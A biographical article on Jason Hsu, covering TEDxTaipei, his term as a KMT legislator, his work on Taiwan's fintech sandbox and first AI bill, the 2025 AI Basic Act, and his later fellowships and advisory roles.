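# Jason Hsu: TEDxTaipei founder, Taiwanese legislator and Harvard fellow

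## Education, TEDxTaipei and the way into parliament

Jason Hsu (許毓仁, Hsu Yu-jen) is a Taiwanese conference organiser and former politician who sat in the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, for the Kuomintang (KMT) party from 2016 to 2020. He is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, where he works on American technology cooperation with allies and on Indo-Pacific security, according to *Jason Hsu, Senior Fellow, Hudson Institute*, a short biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Before politics he was best known for TEDxTaipei, a series of talks run under licence from TED.

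### Education and first jobs

Hsu took a BA in English at National Chengchi University in Taipei. Online biographies date the degree to 2000 and add an exchange period at Monash University in Melbourne. The official bulletin for the January 2016 election, based on details the KMT supplied to the Central Election Commission, lists only Chengchi. It gives his date of birth as 19 July 1978. The bulletin is more reliable than the websites that give 1985, since that year would mean he graduated at about fifteen.

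His other training before parliament consisted of executive courses. According to the introduction to *Jason Hsu*, an interview from December 2016, he received a scholarship from the Amsterdam School of Creative Leadership in 2013 and attended an executive programme in 2015 at Singularity University, a Californian company that teaches managers about fast-moving technologies. He earned his Harvard degree after leaving parliament.

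The order of his early jobs is hard to establish because the biographies list them without dates. In a talk at Tamkang University in October 2014, Hsu said that after graduating he travelled through Central and South America for four months, following Che Guevara's route. He said an email from a roommate then led him to move to San Francisco, where he started his first business, doing online marketing for software developers. The university's newspaper reported the talk in *TEDx Taipei共同創辦人 許毓仁 刺激思考 主動創造未來* (莊博鈞, 2015).

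He also worked at Taiwan News, an English-language news outlet in Taipei. INK Fellows' *Jason Hsu*, a biography from an Indian conference network, describes him as a journalist there. Taiwan Today's *TED talks showcase Taiwan’s innovative thinking* (2012), a profile on a news site with a foreign ministry contact address, calls him an editor. His other early roles also vary by account. Taiwan Today describes him as a volunteer for a UNESCO sustainable development programme in the Chinese city of Xi'an and as a trainer at Nike. The author's note under his We Blog The World post describes him as a journalist reporting on the UNESCO work and a "corporate storyteller" at Nike. The jobs are consistent across the accounts, but the titles are best treated as approximate.

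### From the Big Question to TEDxTaipei

Hsu came across TED while he was in the United States. TED had no scheme at the time for letting outsiders use its name, so in 2008 he copied the format in Taipei as the Big Question (大哉問). He described it to Taiwan Today as a Taiwanese version of TED, an annual open forum where people from different professions discussed current issues. By his count, the first edition had eight speakers and 300 participants. The Big Question was also the name of a company. The election bulletin lists Hsu as its chairman, and the 2016 interview describes it as a social innovation consultancy.

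In 2009 TED opened TEDx, a programme that licenses local organisers to use its brand and format, within its rules, while finding their own speakers and money. Taiwan Today credits Hsu alone with founding TEDxTaipei, which it dates to March 2009 and calls the second TEDx in Asia, after Tokyo. The bulletin, the note at We Blog The World and the Tamkang newspaper all call him "co-founder". That is the safer word, since the first two descriptions came from his own side and he had no reason to understate his role. None of these accounts names another founder. Hsu's title in the following years was curator, and TED lists him as the only organiser of a TEDxTaipei event in September 2010.

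Sponsors were scarce at first because few people in Taiwan had heard of TED. Hsu and his colleagues held small monthly gatherings to explain the idea, and the first official event followed in October 2009, with eight speakers and an audience of 200. A year later, 26 speakers drew 600 people to the hall and more than 20,000 viewers online. The 2011 event had 25 speakers from 11 Asian cities. For the two-day event in September 2012, called "The Future is Now", the organisers announced 36 speakers, their largest programme up to then.

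The team behind TEDxTaipei stayed small. In TEDxTaipei's *用說故事的力量改變世界* (2012), an interview with a university alumni magazine, the team said it had about a dozen people, of whom about five were core members and most of the others were volunteers. Its main difficulty was money, because companies would sponsor an event but seldom the team that ran it, leaving no steady income between events.

The TEDxTaipei team looked for speakers, and some people put themselves forward. Hsu said that only about a tenth were celebrities. He wanted "true storytellers", and Taiwan Today gave the examples of Hsieh Ying-chun, an architect who had spent years rebuilding remote areas after the 1999 earthquake, and Lai Ching-song, who had a master's degree in environmental law and took up farming in Yilan County. TEDxTaipei and the magazine Business Weekly also ran an open contest for speakers under 25. Entrants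 sent in a one-minute film, the selection took place publicly online, and each winner got six minutes at the annual event.

Because TED limits talks to 18 minutes, every speaker first worked through the talk with the team. People used to lecturing for an hour found it hard to cut their material to one point, and the organisers said that even experienced speakers were nervous before going on. Hsu coached the young speakers in presenting their stories.

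Hsu's second role was as a TEDx ambassador, which Taiwan Today describes as helping the programme expand in Asia. INK Fellows gives 2010 as the start date, while the December 2016 interview gives 2011. His post for We Blog The World describes an example of this regional work. Organisers from Taipei, Beijing, Guangzhou and Tokyo helped to set up TEDxShanghai and used the visit to compare methods and look for common goals. Hsu proposed that organisers in different regions share their practices regularly. He was a volunteer in a network that had held more than 4,300 events in 133 countries by September 2012.

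By the middle of the decade his interests had moved towards education. INK Fellows mention a "Starters School", built around projects and peer teaching, and a shared workspace in Taipei called Good Lab. At Tamkang he told students that he wanted to reach 100 million children and hoped to see TEDxTaipei talks in primary and middle school lessons. He also said that Taiwanese candidates made promises that served short-term interests and rarely thought about the island's future, and he partly blamed an education system that restricted pupils' imagination at every stage.

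### The Sunflower Movement and the choice of the KMT

Seven months before that talk, on 18 March 2014, student demonstrators stormed the Legislative Yuan and occupied it for almost a month to protest how the KMT, then in government, was handling a trade agreement with China. According to Ketagalan Media (2014), half a million people joined the largest march, in front of the president's office. The protests became known as the Sunflower Movement and drew many young Taiwanese into politics. Hsu was one of them, according to *Jason Hsu, the New Face of Taiwan’s KMT* (White, 2016), a profile from the Taiwanese news site The News Lens. The natural choice for such a person was the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), then in opposition, or one of the new parties that grew out of the protests, but Hsu accepted a KMT nomination in November 2015.

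In the December 2016 interview, Hsu gave his fullest explanation for choosing the KMT. He belonged to no party when the KMT approached him. The DPP asked him to recommend other people, which he did, but never invited him to stand. He granted that the DPP was probably closer to his own values, but said he would have more impact in the conservative KMT. He argued that any party needs a progressive voice and that a party in crisis will listen to one. The KMT's legislators, he said, were willing to try almost anything, so they were letting him champion LGBT rights, a subject the party had treated as taboo. He added that Taiwan would suffer if the DPP had no serious rival.

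At the INK Asia conference in Singapore in 2016, Hsu described his wish to enter politics, which he compared to a castle he was tired of watching from outside. "I want to get in there, throw weapons into it and create change," he said in INKtalks' *Changing politics with entrepreneurial spirit*.

Hsu was right that the KMT was in trouble when he joined. The sociologist Ho Ming-sho 何明修 (2015) wrote in *看得見的與看不見的太陽花運動*, in the last days of 2015, that the party was barely breathing, and he dated its decline to the local elections of the year before. Hsu's freedom to work on LGBT rights shows that his decision was working out in one area, but it is a weaker reason for joining because he discovered it only after taking his seat. The invitation may also have been less of a surprise than his account suggests. The bulletin lists him as a member of the youth advisory group of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's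 cabinet, which the KMT then controlled. Lin Li-chan, the candidate one place above him on the party's list, had also been a youth adviser, so the party was probably recruiting from people its ministers already knew.

The best argument against Hsu's choice is that he was standing on the KMT's platform, since a list candidate has no separate one. In its bulletin statement, the KMT defended continued exchanges with China on the basis of the "1992 consensus", a formula by which, in the party's reading, both sides accept that there is one China and each defines it in its own way. It also praised the 2015 meeting between the two sides' leaders. Anyone who voted for the list voted for the general approach to China that the Sunflower protesters had distrusted. Hsu could reply that a governing party compromises as well, and in the interview he pointed to the DPP's proposal for heavier fines on Uber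 as a sign that it was turning into a "heavy regulator". That answers the criticism on technology policy, where he cared most, but barely addresses the protesters' complaint about China and the government's handling of the agreement.

### A seat from the party list

Hsu stood as a legislator-at-large, a member who represents no district and enters parliament from a party's ranked list. The *Constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan) Additional Articles*, published by the Office of the President, Republic of China (Taiwan), assigns 73 of the 113 seats to local districts and six to indigenous constituencies. The remaining 34 are divided in proportion to a nationwide party vote among parties that win at least 5 percent of it, and women must make up at least half of those elected from each list. Strong (2015), a reporter at Taiwan News, gave the example of a party that wins 30 percent of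 the vote and gets 30 percent of the at-large seats. The actual share is slightly higher because the calculation excludes votes for parties below the threshold.

Hsu's chances of a seat depended on his rank on the party's list, and he was fifth of the 33 names in the bulletin. Stacy Hsu (2015), in *Candidates specialists in diverse fields*, reported for the Taipei Times that the party regarded the first 12 places as safe. The claim in some online biographies that he "lost the popular vote" makes no sense for a seat of this kind, because no ballot paper listed him as an individual candidate.

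His real contest was inside the KMT. Party rules annul a nomination if more than half of the committee members present vote against it. On 21 November 2015, when 158 members approved the list, 66 opposed Hsu, the most against any nominee. He was 13 votes short of losing his place. Hsu Chiao-hsin, the 26-year-old spokesperson of the party's presidential campaign, had the next most votes against her, with 60, followed by Lin Hsin-hua, who ran the party's Yilan chapter, with 55.

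The Taipei Times (2015) reported complaints about the list as a whole. Yao Chiang-lin, a committee member, said it had too many unfamiliar names and too few people who had done anything for the party, while the director-general of a trade union confederation was placed 19th. The party's chairman, Eric Chu, planned to draw candidates for the 2018 local elections from the list once they had two years' experience in parliament. If that was the purpose, asked Hou Tsai-feng, another member, why were so many of them not running in a district now? The question applied to Hsu, who had no record in the party and was not running in a district. Lee Kuang-yi, a journalist at a newspaper that usually leaned towards the KMT, called the list the "lamest ever in history" and saw only factional bargaining in it. The party's veterans' branch also objected to an established politician, Wang Jin-pyng, the long-time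 speaker of parliament, who was first on the list.

Some people also suspected that Hsu sympathised with the DPP, because at a public forum in August 2015 he had gone down on one knee before Tsai Ing-wen, its chairperson and presidential candidate. Hsu said he had only wanted to lighten the mood, and that of course he supported Chu for president. He told those who had voted against him that their dissent encouraged him to learn from senior members, and that he was determined to bring the KMT closer to the young. Chu defended the nominees as remarkable people in their own fields who would bring different voices into parliament.

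In the election of 16 January 2016, the KMT won 26.9 percent of the party vote. The four parties that passed the threshold won 83.6 percent between them, so the KMT's share of the 34 list seats was 10.9, rounded to 11. Hsu was the third man on the list and needed the party to win six list seats, because women must fill at least half of each party's. He took office on 1 February in a caucus that had shrunk to 35 members, facing a DPP majority with 68 seats.

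## Technology laws and the first AI bill, 2016 to 2020

Because the DPP held a majority, the KMT could pass nothing alone, so Hsu had to win the governing party's votes or try to amend a government bill. He worked mainly on technology policy and believed the state should let firms try new products under supervision before regulating them in full. In a February 2020 Forkast interview, *‘Crypto Congressman’ ex Rep. Jason Hsu*, he complained that Taiwan had a "finance first" mentality. He wanted technology start-ups to change the financial industry instead of the other way round, and thought lawmakers could put innovation first while still protecting investors.

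Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister, made a similar case. Tang said that a firm hindered by a regulation can propose a new one and operate under it for a while instead of fighting in parliament. The objection is that customers bear the risk of the trial. Capital requirements and licences exist because financial firms have failed their customers before, and the firms that ask for an exemption profit from it.

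### How the financial technology sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox exempts a firm from some rules for a limited time while the regulator watches. Britain and Singapore run sandboxes without a special statute. Taiwan needed one because its legal system reserves such exemptions for parliament, as Liu Ying-chen 劉穎蓁 explained in *淺析金融科技監理沙盒制度下之消費者保護機制* (2017). The resulting law, the Financial Technology Development and Innovative Experimentation Act, took effect on 30 April 2018, according to a study-tour report by Taiwan's central bank (2018).

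A parliamentary committee merged six drafts and settled most of the procedure. The Legislative Yuan's gazette, *立法院公報* (2018), prints the committee's text beside all six. An individual, a partnership or a company may apply to the Financial Supervisory Commission, Taiwan's financial regulator, to test a product that counts as financial business requiring a licence. The application must cover the source of funds, what is new about the product, the scale and length of the test, the risks, data security and a plan for ending the test. Anyone a regulator has removed from a post under the main financial laws in the past five years may not apply.

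A panel then reviews the plan, and the commission has 60 days to decide. The committee wanted outside experts and scholars to hold at least half the panel's seats. The final act guarantees them only a third and bars them from forming a majority, according to Global Law Experts, a legal directory. A successful applicant must start within three months.

The test may last a year, with one extension of up to six months. If parliament would have to amend a law, the commission can grant further extensions, up to three years in all. Applicants send the commission's fintech centre three written copies of their request and an electronic one, according to the Financial Supervisory Commission's *Application for Extending Financial Technology Innovative Experimentation Period*.

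During the test the commission may suspend its own regulations, and those of other agencies if they agree. It cannot suspend an act of parliament, so the sandbox law itself waives the penalties for unlicensed business in nine financial statutes, including the Banking Act, the Securities and Exchange Act and the Insurance Act. A firm can still be prosecuted for business the commission did not approve.

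Under the committee's text, customers keep most of their usual rights. A firm cannot use a contract to escape liability, unfair terms are void, and courts must read an unclear term in the customer's favour. The firm must arrange suitable compensation in advance, and customers can take a dispute to the same ombudsman that handles complaints against banks. If a test seriously harms customers or the market, the commission can end it.

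The firm reports its results within a month of finishing the test, and the commission then has 60 days to assess them. Even with a good assessment, the firm must still apply for a licence under the ordinary law. After a successful test, the commission has to review its rules and can introduce the firm to partners or funds. If a statute is an obstacle, the committee gave the commission three months from the end of the test to draft an amendment.

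### What Hsu proposed and what the committee took

The Taipei Times reported in January 2017 that the regulator was already writing its own sandbox bill, and the cabinet approved a version on 4 May. The other five drafts came from the New Power Party, a small party that grew out of the Sunflower protests, and from four groups of legislators, the largest of which was Hsu's, with 29 members. Most of his articles repeat the cabinet's wording. In an explanatory note, he wrote that lawmakers should not leave out legal immunity for officials, which suggests he was responding to a text he had already seen.

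| | Cabinet's bill | Hsu's draft | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test period | Six months | One year | One year |
| Extensions | One, up to six months | Two, up to six months each | Up to six months each, three years in all |
| Kind of innovation | Technology | Technology, business model or use | Technology or business model |
| Review panel | No quota | At least half from related industries | At least half experts and scholars |
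| Immunity for officials | None | For the length of the test | None |
| Help for firms | Advice, partners and funds | Also tax breaks, loan guarantees and access to a start-up share board | Advice, partners and funds |

The committee agreed with Hsu on the one-year period and on business models. The New Power Party and a group led by Hsu's KMT colleague Tseng Ming-chung had also proposed up to a year, and the DPP's Yu Wan-ju had included business models in her draft. The law's name came from the New Power Party. The committee did not adopt most of the proposals that only Hsu had made. It rejected his entire extra chapter of support for the industry, which included a fintech cluster and encouragement for patents. It also left out his proposals to have a cabinet minister settle disputes between ministries and to let firms adjust their business model during a test.

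Hsu's most useful idea was to let a firm that had successfully completed its trial keep trading, with the same exemptions, while parliament changed the law. Without this, the firm's business could still be illegal until the change passed. The committee did not adopt the idea, though the three-year limit in the final act eases the problem by allowing longer trials. In *我國金融科技創新實驗落地機制之檢視與構建*, two scholars, Peng Jin-lung and Tsang Cheng-yun, also found the cabinet's plan for the period after a trial incomplete. They proposed different kinds of licence for newcomers, depending on their business. Peng later became the commission's chairman.

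Hsu's chapter on customers' rights is almost word for word the same as the cabinet's, so the charge that sandboxes weaken consumer protection does not fit his draft well. The charge that they serve industry fits better, because he wanted people from related industries to fill at least half of the panel that approves tests. Under his draft, the regulator was to avoid choosing the applicant's rivals or people with a conflict of interest, but even a neutral member of the industry has reason to favour lenient precedents. Some legislators thought the committee's milder version also went too far. Huang Kuo-chang of the New Power Party formally recorded his disagreement with the article on suspending regulations. Liu criticised the cabinet's bill from the opposite side, suggesting that the regulator be allowed to fit customer protections to each test, which would lower firms' costs.

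In 2017 the Taipei Times wrote that the government expected sandbox applications from peer-to-peer lenders, digital insurers and blockchain firms, among others. The regulator has approved only nine applications since the launch, and none in the latest two years counted by The Legal 500, a guide to law firms. Firms successfully carried out four of the nine. One applicant, the established broker SinoPac Securities, wanted to sell electronic gift vouchers for shares on a Korean model, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. With so few tests, the act has not changed Taiwan's financial industry or produced much evidence on whether sandboxes endanger customers. The regulator has since asked the public how to change it, according to Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Wu's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory Policy from Passive Defense to Active Assistance* (2025), proposes rebuilding it so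 that officials actively help applicants.

### Testing unmanned vehicles

On 30 November 2018, parliament passed the Unmanned Vehicles Technology Innovative Experimentation Act, which extended the sandbox method to driverless cars, drones and unmanned boats. A developer submits a test plan to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which can lift particular transport rules for the trial. A test lasts a year at first and can be extended to a total of four years. The safety objection is stronger here than in finance, where sandbox customers sign a contract, because a driverless car can hit a pedestrian who never agreed to take part.

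Hsu's biographies credit him with initiating or passing several technology laws. For the fintech act, he led one of six groups of sponsors, and the regulator had already taken up the subject. A biography's mention of the vehicle act likewise doesn't prove that he wrote it.

### The "Crypto Congressman"

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, nicknamed Hsu the "Crypto Congressman". Hsu set up a cross-party group of legislators on blockchain and cryptocurrency and promoted an industry body through which firms would agree on their own standards. He also spoke of making Taiwan a "crypto island", with a special economic zone where foreign blockchain companies could have their headquarters.

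The main dispute over rules concerned security token offerings, which are sales of digital tokens that count as securities. Under the commission's 2019 rules, a company could raise up to NT$30 million this way without a full securities filing, but a larger offering had to go through the fintech sandbox first. Only professional investors could buy the tokens, and individuals could invest no more than NT$300,000 in each offering.

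Just after leaving office, Hsu told Forkast that these restrictions were too strict. He doubted that companies would find a licence worth having, and said Taiwan was losing momentum while Singapore published its own guidelines and issued digital banking licences. He blamed the election campaign for putting "pretty much everything" on hold for six months, although he also said the commission had issued the new guidelines during that time. He objected more to the content of the rules than to the delay. The argument for the limits is that token sales were new and small investors had lost money in many earlier cryptocurrency sales. Hsu accepted that regulation protects honest firms, but he did not say how much an ordinary investor should be allowed to lose.

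He planned to keep advising legislators and to hand the cross-party group to whoever wanted to lead it. By then he also spoke for the industry as co-chair of the Taiwan FinTech Association.

### The first AI bill

In May 2019, Hsu and 20 other legislators proposed a Basic Act for AI Development (人工智慧發展基本法), member's bill no. 23371. In Taiwan, a basic act sets principles and duties for government and leaves detailed rules to later laws. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), Chang Chung-hsin 章忠信, a legal scholar who used to work at Taiwan's intellectual property office, calls the 2019 bill the country's first legislative proposal on AI.

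The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended on 31 January 2020, because bills not passed by the end of a term do not carry over. Later legislators who wanted an AI law had to start again. The Taiwan People's Party, a newer opposition party, did so in September 2022, and other legislators followed with their own drafts. The Taiwan Law Review, a law journal, published another complete draft, *人工智慧基本法草案* (2023).

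Ko Chih-en, a KMT legislator, gave a different history in August 2025, telling a parliamentary meeting that President Tsai Ing-wen's government had unveiled a draft AI basic act in 2019, the Taipei Times reported. The government published guidelines for AI research that year, not a draft act. The science ministry drew them up with four universities and released them in September, according to *Taiwan science ministry and universities launch AI development guidelines* (Strong, 2019). Chang dates the cabinet's work on an act to 2024. Ko may have confused the guidelines with the bill from May, which came from a member of her own party. Her claim that the government had been slow was better supported, since the cabinet still had not sent parliament a bill by then.

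### The AI Basic Act of 2025

The National Science and Technology Council announced an 18-article draft of the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 15 July 2024 (TIPLO, *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act*, 2024). The following February, the cabinet moved the work to the Ministry of Digital Affairs because that ministry was responsible for managing AI risks and governing data. The cabinet approved a bill on 28 August 2025 (TIPLO, *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island*, 2025). Parliament passed the act on 23 December (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*), and the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026.

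The official text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026), has 20 articles, nearly all about what the government must do. Article 4 lists seven principles for promoting AI. The first five, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* lists in English, cover sustainability, people's freedom to decide for themselves, the handling of personal data, protection against attacks and failures, and openness about how AI systems reach their results. The other two are fairness and accountability.

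Later articles require the premier to chair a national AI strategy committee that meets at least once a year. The digital ministry must write a framework for classifying AI risks, which other ministries then use to write rules for their own fields. Products that officials judge high-risk need clear warnings, and the government must decide who is liable when such systems cause harm and how victims get compensation. Research is exempt from the liability article until a developer tests a system in the real world or offers it to users. Officials must assess the risks before using AI in their own work and help people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Ministries have two years, until January 2028, to bring their existing rules into line with the law.

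Because the act sets no penalties, Chang groups it with the "soft law" of Britain, Japan and Singapore rather than with the laws of the European Union and South Korea, which punish companies that break AI rules. He considers the lack of penalties a smaller fault than the failure to define what rights people have when others develop and use AI. Civic groups had made similar complaints about the 2024 draft. The Judicial Reform Foundation, which campaigns on the courts and civil rights, argued that individual freedom needs legally recognised rights and a workable, accountable system. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* objected to an article under which officials were to interpret other laws so as not to hinder new technology.

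Article 11 now contains a similar rule. Where laws conflict, officials are to give priority to new technology and services, provided these respect the seven principles. Chang traces the article to two groups of legislators, one led by the KMT's Ko Ju-chun, and not to the cabinet. He doubts it can work, because a general act cannot override a more specific one such as the Copyright Act. The article also directs the government to provide "fair use" for AI training, but fair use is an exception to copyright that only parliament or a court can establish. The government defends a basic act on the grounds that ministries can use their knowledge of their own fields to write the binding rules later. The two-year deadline is therefore important, because the principles protect few people without those rules.

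Hsu's bill was early, but the record shows little connection between it and the act. Both are basic acts on AI, though the act's title omits "development". Chang starts the legislative history with the 2019 bill but traces none of the act's provisions to it, though he links several to members' bills from the 2020s. Article 11 also lets ministries set up testing environments for new AI products, the method Hsu favoured for finance. But Taiwan had been running sandboxes for seven years by 2025, so legislators did not need to take the idea from him.

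### Same-sex marriage and the end of his term

More legislators sided with Hsu on same-sex marriage, but few were from his own party. In late 2016 he sponsored one of several bills to amend the Civil Code to let same-sex couples marry. The Constitutional Court ruled in May 2017 that the existing law was unconstitutional and gave parliament two years to fix it. After voters rejected changing the Civil Code in a November 2018 referendum, the cabinet proposed a separate law.

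Parliament passed that law on 17 May 2019, making Taiwan the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. The central article, which allows couples to register a marriage, won by 66 votes to 27. Hsu voted for it with a few KMT colleagues. The KMT had given him the freedom he described in 2016, but most of the party opposed the article. The DPP had a majority, so the law did not depend on his vote.

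Hsu lost his seat in the January 2020 election because the KMT did not give him a winning place on its party list. The KMT won 13 list seats, two more than in 2016, so the fifth place he had held then would have been enough to re-elect him. Forkast attributed his departure to the DPP's victory. The DPP did keep its majority, but it fell from 68 seats to 61, while the KMT rose from 35 at the start of his term to 38.

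## Harvard and other posts since 2020

When his term ended on 31 January 2020, Hsu moved into research and advisory work, first at universities in Britain and the United States and later at the Hudson Institute. He also advised several companies. The dates of these roles are harder to establish than those of his years in parliament because most of them come from short biographies on his hosts' websites. The Milken Institute, an American think tank that holds conferences, warns that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not verify them. Its biography of Hsu is almost identical to one that Hudson used, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

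| Date | Post | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | International Visitor Leadership Program, US State Department | Exchange visit, while in parliament |
| 2021 | Visiting research fellow, University of Oxford | Research |
| 2022 | Eisenhower Fellowship | Exchange programme |
| By March 2023 | Draper Hills Summer Fellow, Stanford University | Summer course |
| By March 2023 | Senior research fellow, Ash Center, Harvard | Research and teaching |
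| About 2023 | Visiting scholar, Paul Tsai China Center, Yale | Research |
| Probably 2023–24 | Mason Fellow, Harvard | Master's degree |
| During the Mason fellowship | Senior adviser, WestExec Advisors | Consultancy |
| From July 2024 | Senior adviser, Liquid AI | Company adviser |
| 2024 | Visiting fellow, Hudson Institute | Think tank |
| By November 2025 | Senior fellow, Hudson Institute | Think tank |

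### Oxford and the exchange programmes

Hsu's first American fellowship was the International Visitor Leadership Program, which he joined in 2019 while still a legislator. The State Department program brings foreign politicians and professionals to the United States to meet their counterparts.

Oxford's politics department appointed Hsu a visiting research fellow in 2021, according to *Developing a “Porcupine” Innovation Defense Strategy for Taiwan* (2023), a U.S. Naval War College notice for a talk he gave at the college. He worked on a cyber security research programme with Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations. The notice names no publication from the programme. Among Hsu's later biographies, the USCC version mentions Oxford only as one of the universities where he has lectured, and Hudson's leaves it out.

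In its notice, the war college also says he founded an Indo-Pacific Cybersecurity Alliance under a State Department training scheme whose workshop drew officials from 15 countries. It does not say when the alliance began or what it did afterwards.

Hsu then received a 2022 Eisenhower Fellowship, which sends mid-career professionals abroad to meet people in their field. The Org, an online directory of company staff, dates it to June and lists him as the only representative from Taiwan. He also attended the Draper Hills summer programme at Stanford's centre on democracy, development and the rule of law. His biographies give no year for it, but he had completed it by the war college talk in March 2023. These programmes offer training and contacts, so they are better evidence of who chose to invite him than of any research he did.

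### Two roles at Harvard

Hsu was both a researcher and a student at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. Biographies tend to treat the two roles as one because both had the title of fellow.

He did his research at the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. The earliest dated record of the post is the war college notice of 29 March 2023, which lists his subjects as AI, semiconductors, cyber security and geopolitics. According to the WestExec biography, he also taught seminars on Taiwan, export controls and risks to the chip supply. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the commentary site Project Syndicate published three of his articles, two of them co-written, on the chipmaker TSMC, American support for Taiwan and satellite communications. The site identifies him as a Harvard fellow, but it uses the same description for all three articles,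 so this does not prove that he was already there in December 2022.

Hsu was a Mason Fellow as part of his master's degree. According to a study report by 王巧瑩, a Taiwanese diplomat who took the same course, the mid-career Master in Public Administration requires at least seven years of work experience. The diplomat's year had 241 students from 58 countries, with an average of 14 years of experience, including a former vice-president of Ecuador and a deputy mayor of Kyiv. The school enrols students from developing and recently developed countries, including Taiwan, as Mason Fellows, and invites them to extra summer classes and occasional talks with officials and scholars. Mason Fellows are therefore degree students, and the title does not imply a research appointment.

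Hsu's biographies confirm the degree but omit the year. The academic year 2023–24 fits best, because the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference, lists him as a current Mason Fellow on a page with a 2024 copyright notice, and the biographies from his time at Liquid AI, which began in July 2024, describe the fellowship as past. However, WestExec's text calls him a current Mason Fellow in one paragraph and a senior research fellow in the next. He may have held both positions at once or carried the older title over from an earlier biography.

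### The Yale war game

As a visiting scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, Hsu led a research team in designing a war game about a blockade of the Taiwan Strait. In a war game, players act as governments or armed forces and respond to one another's moves in an invented crisis. The game is the largest single project in his biographies from these years. His Yale post overlapped with his research at Harvard, since the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, lists the two together.

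According to the USCC biography, the game focused on grey-zone warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The Oslo Freedom Forum gives him a smaller role, saying he "helped design" the game and a strategy for making the whole of Taiwanese society more resilient.

Neither Hsu nor Yale appears to have published a report on the game, so its scenario, players, moves and findings are unknown. The biographies credit Hsu only with the design, so it may never have been played. There can be good reasons to keep such an exercise private. Serving officers and officials speak more freely in private, and a detailed account of Taiwan's weak points would be useful to China. But without a report, nobody outside the team can check what the designers assumed about Chinese ships, American help or Taiwan's fuel stocks. Those assumptions largely decide the result of a blockade game, so this one cannot support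 a claim about how a blockade would end.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published a full report on a comparable exercise. In *Lights Out?* (July 2025), Cancian and Heginbotham describe 26 games on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They found that China could cause serious hardship, above all by attacking Taiwan's energy supply, but that a blockade would be costly and dangerous for Beijing because the pressure to escalate would be hard to contain and could lead to a large war. They concluded that Taiwan and the United States could strengthen deterrence by showing that a blockade would not work.

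*Admiral Richard Chen talks Taiwanese blockade contingency plan*, an article in the student newspaper the Yale Daily News, is the closest thing to a public record of Hsu's own thinking at Yale. It covers a talk on 18 April, in either 2023 or 2024, at which Hsu appeared with Chen before about 30 people, and does not mention the game. Hsu had brought Chen, a former vice-minister of defence, to New Haven to work on semiconductor and AI governance projects. Chen argued that Taiwan was more exposed to a blockade than to a landing, because its west coast has few suitable beaches, and that it should stockpile energy, food, medicine and defensive weapons. Hsu agreed, saying that Taiwan should spend 95 percent of its resources on resilience, energy and the will to fight instead of worrying about an amphibious landing. He also wanted plans for American operational support, to keep up morale and force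 China to lift a blockade.

The later games support his emphasis on energy. They offer less support for the 95 percent figure, because a blockade may turn into a large war, which is a reason to keep preparing for war as well.

### Companies he has advised

Hsu's company posts are harder to date than his fellowships, and the public biographies do not show which of them paid him.

He was "chief initiative officer" of Taiwan AI Labs, a private research organisation in Taipei founded by the software developer Ethan Tu, whose work includes medical AI and tracking online manipulation. According to the Oslo Freedom Forum page, the job had ended by 2024. The Org, a directory, lists it as current, but it does the same for nearly everything Hsu has done, so the conference page is more reliable. Neither source describes his duties there.

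Hsu was a senior adviser at WestExec Advisors while he was a Mason Fellow. Former Obama administration officials founded the Washington consultancy in 2017, and it advises companies on political and security risks, including those of doing business in or near China. Hsu's experience as a Taiwanese legislator and his study of chips were well suited to that work. WestExec keeps most of its clients confidential, so an outsider cannot tell which companies, if any, he helped.

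Hsu's best-documented company post is at Liquid AI, where he became senior adviser on policy and international partnerships in July 2024, according to The Org. The company grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is based in Boston. It builds general-purpose AI models that use less energy than most and can run on a phone, laptop, car or satellite, according to the World Economic Forum's *Liquid AI*. Hsu's job was to shape "the policy and regulation directions of artificial intelligence safety and ethics", according to Hudson's earlier biography. This broad description doesn't name any law or policy paper he worked on.

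The Org, a staff directory, also lists Hsu as a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic Cyberspace + International Studies and at America's Frontier Fund, which invests in technologies it considers important to national security. It lists him as a venture partner at the Outliers Fund and an advisory board member at RunSafe Security, an American firm that protects the software inside industrial and military equipment from attack. The institutional biographies mention none of these four positions, so they need confirmation from a better source.

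The same caution applies to one online biography's claim that Hsu was an executive of the Hsinchu Lioneers, a professional basketball team in northern Taiwan. The timing is possible, because the club started in September 2020, a few months after he left parliament. But Hu Lung-chih was the club's president in its early seasons, Kenny Kao was its first general manager, and Hsu's own biographies never mention basketball. He may have had a lesser role.

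### Hudson and his outside interests

Hsu had joined Hudson as a visiting fellow by 2024. He was a senior fellow by 3 November 2025, when the institute used that title in announcing him as host of a conversation on American leadership in AI with Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk still called him a senior fellow on 21 September 2026.

Much of his visible work at Hudson brings officials and companies together. On 19 November 2025 he was one of four moderators at a conference on AI and national security, where some of the 13 speakers came from technology firms. On 11 December he moderated a panel on joint weapons development and production by the United States and Taiwan. Its speakers included Lee Hsi-min, a retired Taiwanese admiral, and Brandon Tseng, a founder of the American drone maker Shield AI. On 19 December he spoke on AI cooperation between the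 two countries alongside Ethan Tu, whose organisation he had once worked for.

In March 2026 he testified to a US congressional commission in Washington about threats to Taiwan's undersea cables, the news site Focus Taiwan reported.

Hsu's role at Liquid AI shows the difficulty of combining such work with advising companies. His job there was to influence how governments regulate AI, while at Hudson he worked on technology policy for an audience that includes the people who write the rules. Any AI company stands to gain or lose from those rules. An adviser may believe everything he publishes and still focus more on the problems his company has told him about.

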